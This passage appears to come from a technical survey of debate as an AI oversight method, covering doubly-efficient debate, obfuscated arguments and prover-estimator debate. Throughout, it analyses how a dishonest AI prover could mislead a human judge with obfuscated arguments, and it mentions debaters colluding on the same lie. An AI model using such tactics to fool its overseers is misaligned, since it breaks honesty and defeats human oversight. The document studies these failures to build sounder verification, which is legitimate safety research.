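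The single-prover protocol of Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum covers computations with the same limits on time and memory, but without an oracle. Its verifier takes about $S^2$ steps for a program with $S$ bits of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the program runs for a million steps with 1,000 bits of memory, verifying it takes about as many steps as running it. The debate's verifier reads 20 memory states, or 2.5 kilobytes. The debate needs neither probabilistically checkable proofs nor checksums, and its verifier never errs as long as one side is honest.

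Debate can also handle the game of a million moves on a board with a million positions, which was too large for the single-prover protocol. Working out the game's table of outcomes takes about $10^{12}$ steps and a million bits of memory, so the verifier reads 40 states, about 5 megabytes in total. Two provers who have that table could instead play the game, sending 125 kilobytes at one bit per move.

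### Cross-examination

If the program needs a lot of memory, even a few memory states can be too long for the verifier to read. In the cross-examination protocol, the proponent writes out the entire run of $M$, the opponent names one step that it considers wrong, and the verifier reads only that step and the few entries it depends on. Naming one of $10^{12}$ steps takes 40 bits, and the amount the verifier reads no longer depends on the size of the memory.

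As in Kilian's protocol, the prover has to fix its record before it learns which entries the verifier will read. The parties ensure this by questioning separate copies of the prover that cannot communicate with each other, instead of using a hash tree. If the prover is a language model, they only need to delete the earlier messages from its context before asking again. The record also does not have to be a probabilistically checkable proof, because the opponent can locate the fault.

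*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a verifier has to read. For a circuit with $s$ gates, $\log_2 s + 3$ bits are enough: $\log_2 s$ for the location of the gate the opponent points to, and three for that gate's claimed output and two inputs. A circuit of $10^{12}$ gates takes 43 bits. For a problem in PSPACE, the provers first hold an ordinary debate. The proponent then writes out the verifier's own computation of the verdict, and the opponent points to a faulty gate in it. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, about $\log_2 n$ bits are also necessary, because a verifier that reads $q$ bits, choosing each after seeing the previous one, can reach at most about $2^q$ different places.

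The paper's figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input is this minimum. If computing the verdict on that input takes a circuit of $n^3$ gates, the bound is 63 bits. The result for all of PSPACE also assumes provers with unlimited computing power. It is an open question how many bits the verifier must read when the provers are bounded.

### Judges who are not sure

People may answer the same question differently on different days, and halving fails when the answers are random. Suppose a judge answers "yes" to each of 10,000 questions with probability 1/2. A dishonest proponent can claim that every answer was "yes". This would almost never happen, but each answer is plausible on its own, so the opponent has no particular step to challenge. Irving and colleagues noticed this problem in 2018 and left it open.

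The 2023 protocol for uncertain judges takes the luck out of the proponent's hands. For each question that $M$ asks:

1. The proponent states the probability $\hat p$ that the judge would say "yes".
2. Each prover picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so the result is uniformly random if either of them is honest.
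3. The answer counts as "yes" if the result is at most $\hat p$.
4. The opponent may stop the debate and challenge $\hat p$. The verifier then puts the question to the judge many times and decides for the proponent if the share of "yes" answers is close to $\hat p$.

If the opponent never objects, the verifier accepts the result of the run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The proponent leaves out a study and states that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If the opponent objects, raters examine only that study, and the proponent wins if about three quarters of them see a flaw.

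Many small lies can still change the result. Suppose $M$ accepts if at least 5,100 of the 10,000 answers are "yes". If the judge says "yes" half of the time, $M$ accepts in about 2% of runs. If the proponent claims a 52% chance of "yes" for every question, $M$ accepts in about 98%. But telling 52% from 50% reliably takes several thousand answers to a single question, nearly as many as $M$ asks for in total.

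The theorem therefore requires that small changes in the judge's probabilities have a limited effect on the result. The program $M$ is $K$-Lipschitz at a judge $O$ if, for every other judge $O'$ and every input,

$$\big|\Pr[M^{O}=1]-\Pr[M^{O'}=1]\big| \;\le\; K\cdot\max_z \big|\Pr[O(z)=1]-\Pr[O'(z)=1]\big|.$$

The verifier has to check a probability to within a fraction of $1/K$, which takes on the order of $K^2$ answers. This saves work only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt T$. In the example, $K$ is at least 48. For a majority vote on 10,000 questions with a judge who says "yes" 60% of the time, $K$ is only about 9, because the result changes only if the probabilities fall by roughly 10 percentage points.

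A program that accepts only if all 10,000 answers are "yes" can have a $K$ of 10,000, in which case the verifier would do better to ask every question. If the judge leans at least 90% one way on every question, $M$ can reduce $K$ to about 4 by asking each question 101 times and taking the majority answer. This repetition would not make random spot checks reliable for universal claims, because a cheating prover can confine its false answers to one question that the checks could miss. In a debate, the opponent finds that question.

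As published, the protocol needs about 20 million answers to the challenged question even for $K=1$. The verifier then accepts a true claim with probability at least $3/5$ and a false one with probability at most $2/5$. Repeating the debate can widen this gap. A sharper analysis would probably show that far fewer answers suffice, since about 400 are enough to estimate a single probability to within five percentage points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4, with somewhat different constants.

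### What the proponent must write out

All these protocols assume that a human with enough patience could check the whole computation, and that the provers can produce it. The proponent may supply a witness, such as a plan with reasons for each part, so that the program $M$ only has to check the plan step by step and need not find the solution itself. The work required stays essentially the same, not counting the work of finding the witness.

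The witness for an alternating claim is a strategy. Take the claim that, whichever two of 1,000 machines an attacker infects, some response contains the infection. An engineer can judge whether a given response works. The proponent writes a table with a response for each of the 499,500 pairs. The honest opponent predicts the engineer's verdict on every row and names a row that fails, and the engineer judges only that row. The opponent can therefore defeat the claim with a single attack that no response contains, which 200 random spot checks would almost certainly miss.

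If the attacker can infect ten machines, the table has about $2.6\cdot 10^{23}$ rows, too many for any prover to write down, so the proponent needs a shorter argument. It might divide the attacks into a few thousand groups, give one response for each group, and argue that the groups cover every attack and that each response works against every attack in its group. The engineer must be able to judge every step of this argument. Whether such an argument exists depends on the network, and the theorems don't help find one.

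Longer games run into the same limit, since a strategy for 200 single-bit moves is too long to write down. The provers can still play the 200 moves and ask the judge about the final position, as in the original debate of 2018, but nobody can guarantee that the honest side will find the winning moves in feasible time.

A proponent who cannot produce a complete argument loses the debate even if the claim is true, so a loss shows only that the argument failed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether some form of debate could keep the honest side efficient without a full transcript that a human could check. The obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose faulty step neither side can feasibly find. With a full transcript, the honest opponent can check every step.

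### The objection about matched provers

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AI models with equal abilities, proper incentives to debate, and truthfulness on one side, which may be unrealistic. Irving and colleagues themselves wrote that the debaters should be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might lie in ways the other cannot refute. They suggested letting a model debate a copy of itself.

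The theorems on doubly-efficient debate partly answer the point about abilities. In the halving protocol, a proponent with a trillion times the opponent's computing power still loses if its claim is false, provided the opponent can run $M$. The honest side therefore needs enough computing power for the task, but it doesn't need to match its rival. This result assumes a judge who behaves like an oracle, so it gives no protection against a model that can persuade a person to approve a false step.

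An honest prover must be able to predict the judge, and the protocols for a judge with fixed answers assume that it does so without error. If a proponent with a true claim predicts 10,000 judgements with an error rate of 0.1%, its record contains about ten errors, and an opponent can win by finding one of them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether approximate knowledge of the judge would be enough.

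The point about truthfulness is harder to meet. The theorems show that the honest side has a winning strategy, so a zero-sum game rewards honesty when both sides play well. They do not show that training will find this strategy or keep to it. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both models learn to be honest and lose the ability to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, so that whichever model lies again first wins. They also warn against rewarding both models whenever both seem honest, because the two could then agree on the same lie.

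Copies of one model are equally strong, but they tend to miss the same errors. If the opponent overlooks the false step, the verifier accepts the false claim, and repeating the debate does not help if the opponent overlooks that step every time. The spot-check protocols of Chen and colleagues do not depend on an opponent. If a contract has one bad passage in 10,000, 200 random checks find it 2% of the time, while a competent opponent exposes it with one question to the judge. If both models wrongly approve the same 3% of the passages, the debate exposes none of them, but 200 random checks almost certainly find at least one. A verifier that can obtain 201 judgements can use both methods.

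## Arguments whose flaws neither prover can find

The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires writing the argument out in full. If an argument is too long for that, the provers can split the claim into subclaims and expand only those that the opponent challenges. But the opponent has to know which subclaim is false, and a dishonest proponent can choose subclaims so that nobody can tell which one is false.

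In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called such cases obfuscated arguments and illustrated them with prime numbers. One can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. If an odd number $N$ is prime, dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves the remainder 1. For $N = 91$, $2^{12} = 4096$ leaves the remainder 1, so $2^{90} = (2^{12})^7\cdot 2^6$ leaves $2^6 = 64$. Therefore 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

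A test of this kind takes about 2,000 squarings for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring competition. The number is the product of two large primes, but nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Suppose a dishonest proponent claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it were composite, it would have a prime factor below its square root, about $2^{1024}$. The proponent therefore splits the claim into two subclaims, that there is no prime factor up to some number $X$ and that there is none between $X$ and the square root. It chooses $X$ so that both subclaims seem equally likely to be false. The opponent knows from the test that one of them is false, but it can only guess which. Whichever one it picks, the proponent splits that range again.

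The proponent only has to name one number per round. An opponent that always picked the right half would find the factor after about 1,000 rounds, so its winning strategy would be a fast factoring algorithm. The honest opponent therefore has to solve a much harder problem than the dishonest proponent.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this argument to fool a judge, because the opponent could explain that testing a number is far easier than factoring it. But similar arguments exist for other claims. To defend a false claim $F$, the proponent picks a statement $A$ that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$ ("$A$ implies $F$"). Exactly one of the two is false. The proponent then defends $A$ with another uncertain statement $B$, by asserting $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. If $A$ is false, exactly one of these is false, and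 which one depends on whether $B$ is true. After 20 rounds of such splits, the argument consists of about a million statements, only one of which is false, and neither prover knows which.

A judge can't distrust every long argument in which the opponent suspects a flaw but can't find it, because a dishonest opponent can claim to suspect a flaw in a true argument with a million steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

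### Physics debates between people

Barnes and Christiano found the problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They chose judges who answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the questions would be hard for them. They also changed the rules to stop simpler tricks. For example, if a debater made an ambiguous statement, the other side could question that debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. This kept the debater from reinterpreting the statement later.

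Obfuscated arguments still worked under the new rules. The researchers built them for questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and as far as they could tell, they could do so for every physics question they studied. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every statement. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Two had about 30 statements each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The largest disagreement about any final statement was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

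This shows that skilled people can construct such arguments, but it does not measure how often judges fall for them. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

They concluded that if the provers run in polynomial time, one can trust debate only for claims in MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins, and not for all of PSPACE. In practice, an argument has to be short enough for the provers to check in full, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws, which random checks can find.

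### An opponent that gives probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and no longer has to locate the flaw. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) announced the protocol. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, July 2026) corrected the theory behind it.

The prover begins by answering the question, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with this probability matches its answer. Then each round goes as follows:

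1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability $p$ for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into $q$ subclaims. An agreed rule determines the truth of the claim from the truth of the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw picks one combination according to these probabilities, and the rule turns it into a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false). If the prover said "too low", it gains the result minus $p$. If it said "too high", it gains $p$ minus the result.
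5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with the estimator's probability for it.

After the last split, the judge's answer replaces the random result. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes in each round are $\rho$ times those in the previous round, where $\rho$ is fixed.

In the debate about RSA-2048, the estimator assigns probability 0 to the claim that the number is prime. Suppose the prover splits the possible divisors into four ranges that are equally likely to contain the factor. The estimator can assign probability $1/4$ to each of the four "no divisor here" subclaims being the only false one. Each subclaim is then true with probability $3/4$, but the probability that all four are true is 0, which matches the estimate for the original claim.

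The prover now picks a range and must predict whether $3/4$ is too high or too low for it. If the prover can't find the factor, it gains nothing on average from either prediction, and the same is true after every further split. A prover that could find the factor would gain, but an estimator with the same abilities could find it too.

### Why the estimator can keep up

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an estimator can always give probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth, using only somewhat more computing power than the prover. The idea is easiest to see with one subclaim per question. For a question $x$, let $t(x)$ be 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and let $p(x)$ be the estimator's probability. Suppose the prover can compute a function $f$, with values between $-1$ and 1, that detects an error in the sense that

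$$\mathrm{E}_x\big[f(x)\,(t(x)-p(x))\big] \;\ge\; \delta,$$

where the average is over all questions. To correct the error, replace $p(x)$ by $p(x)+\delta f(x)$, and cut off values below 0 or above 1. This lowers the average of $(t(x)-p(x))^2$ by at least $2\delta\cdot\delta-\delta^2 = \delta^2$. If every probability starts at $1/2$, this average starts at $1/4$, so there can be at most $1/(4\delta^2)$ corrections.

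For $\delta = 5\%$, that is 100 corrections, so the resulting estimator computes at most 100 of the prover's functions, however hard the subclaims are. Since no function available to the prover has an average advantage above 5%, the prover can't reliably predict the direction of the estimator's errors.

The proof for $q$ subclaims uses the same idea, but the estimator has to handle $2^q$ combinations of answers, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with $q$. The proof can't serve as a training method, because knowing which way to correct the probabilities requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The theorem shows that a small estimator exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

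### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest estimator can exploit being allowed to express uncertainty. Suppose a claim is true only if all 100 of its subclaims are true, and they all are. The estimator says that the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It therefore gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true, which is consistent with its verdict on the main claim. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only one percentage point on whichever subclaim the prover picks.

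This doesn't work if the claim depends on a majority of five subclaims, all of which are true. To make the majority certainly false, the estimator must give probability only to cases where at least three of the five are false. At most two are true in any such case, so at least one subclaim has a probability of 40% or less. Since that subclaim is true, the prover can point to an error of at least 60%.

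Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition $\rho$-stable if estimating every subclaim to within $e$ of the truth always gives an estimate of the main claim to within $\rho e$. With five true subclaims, majority vote has $\rho = 5/3$, while a rule that requires all five has $\rho = 5$. If 100 subclaims must all hold, $\rho = 100$. Similarly, a software reviewer who doubts one of many overlapping tests can still rely on the others, but doubt about one line of a proof in which every line matters undermines the whole proof.

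The first version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the truth values of the earlier ones, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. The two probabilities can differ greatly. In the example with 100 subclaims, the estimator gives the last subclaim an overall probability of 99%, but a conditional probability of 0 if the first 99 are true.

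The old definition limited only the effect of estimates whose conditional probabilities were all close to the truth, so it did not cover this one. In the corrected proof, the prover looks for the subclaim whose overall probability is most wrong, and the new definition guarantees that this error is large enough. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake.

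The correction also makes the condition less favourable. The old theorem assumed that errors could shrink by half from the subclaims to the main claim. Under the new definition, they can't shrink in general, because the estimator can get all the subclaims wrong at once. If this happens in 10% of its predictions, every subclaim is off by 10%, and so is the main claim.

### What the theorem guarantees

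The theorem covers questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" answer have evidence that someone could check step by step with the judge's help. The prover splits the claim $d$ times into $q$ subclaims, so a full check would involve up to $q^d$ final questions. If an honest prover can answer every subclaim that comes up and its decomposition is $\rho$-stable, its expected reward is at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

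The increasing stakes make this work. Let $e_k$ be the estimator's error on the current claim when $k$ splits remain, and let the stakes at that point be $\rho^{-k}$. By stability, and because the prover picks the subclaim with the largest error, the honest prover's expected gain in this round is at least

$$\rho^{-k}(e_k-\rho\,e_{k-1}) \;=\; \rho^{-k}e_k-\rho^{-(k-1)}e_{k-1}.$$

When these gains are summed, the middle terms cancel, leaving $\rho^{-d}e_d-e_0$. The judge's answer adds $e_0$. The initial reward contributes $\rho^{-(d+1)}(1-e_d)$, so the total is never below $\rho^{-(d+1)}$. An estimator that lies about the main claim only increases the prover's reward.

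A dishonest prover does worse. For every prover strategy and every $\eta > 0$, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below

$$\rho^{-(d+1)}\cdot\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]+\eta.$$

For inputs of length $n$, this estimator is a circuit with about $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$ gates, each of which may run the prover's strategy. This half of the theorem does not require stability, so obfuscated and unstable arguments do not help the prover on average.

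Together the two halves show that the prover benefits from honesty in a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then chooses its best reply. If suitable arguments exist for almost all questions, then in every such approximate equilibrium the prover answers less than a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of questions wrongly, where $\varepsilon$ sets how exact the equilibrium and the estimates have to be. This bound holds on average, so the judge may still reach a wrong verdict on a particular question.

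The guaranteed rewards can be very small. With majority votes over five true subclaims and 10 splits, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only about $1/276$, compared with one in 49 million if all the subclaims must hold. The estimator can also require a lot of computation. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ in the majority example, the bound is more than $10^{16}$ runs of the prover's strategy, even without the factor $n$ and hidden constants, while the full tree has only about 10 million final questions. The bound grows more slowly than the tree, so the estimator saves work only in much deeper debates.

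If the only arguments the prover can find for a true claim are unstable, the protocol may reject them, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated arguments for false claims.

### Random choices without an estimator

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the stability condition but do without the estimator's probabilities. The prover splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. The opponent then assigns each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$, so that the weights in any set $B$ add up to at least 1 if reversing the answers in $B$ would change the result. The smallest possible total weight is the $\rho$ of the decomposition:

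$$\rho \;=\; \min \sum_{i=1}^{q} t_i \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such } B.$$

If $\rho$ exceeds an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the prover's answer to the main claim is wrong, correcting its false answers to the subclaims would change the result. The false answers therefore have total weight at least 1, and the opponent picks one of them with probability at least $1/\rho$. After $d$ splits, the opponent has caught the prover with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

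For example, the prover might claim that most of 99 published studies support a conclusion, and say that 66 of them do. If at most 49 actually do, at least 17 of the 66 answers are false, so checking one at random finds a false answer with probability at least $17/66$, or about 26%. If the prover says that only 50 studies support the conclusion, a single false answer could change the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

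The opponent needs to understand how the result depends on the subclaims, but it does not need to know which of them are false. Honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. With 10 rounds of majority votes over three subclaims, all claimed to be true, $\rho^d$ is about 58, so about 270 debates expose a false claim with probability above 99%, while the full tree has 59,049 final questions.

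Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if the provers and the judge can only query human judgement as a black box. If every decomposition in the tree has sensitivity at least $\rho$ and all the final questions are different, a reliable check takes on the order of $\rho^d$ queries, even with an honest opponent's help. This count includes the opponent's queries, so it is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge answers a single question. Chen and colleagues' robust computations, which tolerate a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers, have sensitivity at most $1/\varepsilon$.

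### Alternating claims and the open problems

Neither paper addresses whether alternating claims tend to be stable, but Li and colleagues' definition suggests that they usually are not. A true "there is" claim has $\rho = 1$, because the prover can name one response that works. A true "for all" claim over $q$ cases has $\rho = q$, because one exception would refute it. In the game of 40 single-bit moves, each of the opponent's 20 turns contributes a factor of 2 and each of player E's turns a factor of 1. The product is $2^{20}$, the number of lines of play in E's winning strategy. By this inference, a debate that picks its path at random would have to be repeated about a million times before it was likely to expose a single losing line.

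Some safety claims could probably be made more stable. One option is to claim only that a defence stops 99% of attacks. Another is to support a general claim with several independent lines of evidence and let the majority decide, but then the judge has to accept that the evidence covers every attack, and that claim may itself be unstable.

Several pieces of evidence are also more reliable together if their errors are independent. If each of three pieces misleads the judge 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of cases when the errors are independent, but in 10% when they always occur together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under the original definition of stability, a stable decomposition is possible if there is enough independent evidence for every judgement. They noted that questioning the judge cannot establish that the evidence is independent.

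How to recognize independent evidence is one of the open problems in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of its Alignment Project, which predates the correction. Human biases make the problem harder, because different judges often share them. The agenda also raises these questions about prover-estimator debate:

- Can someone construct the estimator in polynomial time under natural assumptions? UK AISI suspects that exponential time is necessary in general.
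- Which factors in the estimator's cost are unavoidable, and how accurately must an honest prover judge probabilities?
- What happens if a mostly stable argument has one delicate step, such as interpreting the task correctly at the start? The theorems assume that everyone already knows the right answer to such steps.
- Can a protocol bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscation?
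- Can the estimator keep the prover from steering the debate towards questions that people systematically get wrong?
- If no correct answer is within reach, can a weaker guarantee ensure that the model gives its honest best guess?

Li and colleagues' protocol avoids the question of how to construct the estimator, but their lower bound shows that the limits set by stability remain as long as human judgement is a black box.

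*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how debate could be used to justify a whole AI system. It lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among its requirements, along with good human input and guarantees that the model explores enough alternatives during training. Prover-estimator debate provides such a solution only where stable arguments exist. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break claims into parts.

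Neither Brown-Cohen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report testing their protocols with language models. Li and colleagues cite 2025 work that trained models for mathematics in a similar way, with one model criticizing a proof and another criticizing the criticism. For future experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the two models different tasks and updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, so that the prover always learns against a strong reply. The estimator's probabilities could come from repeated sampling or from the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words.
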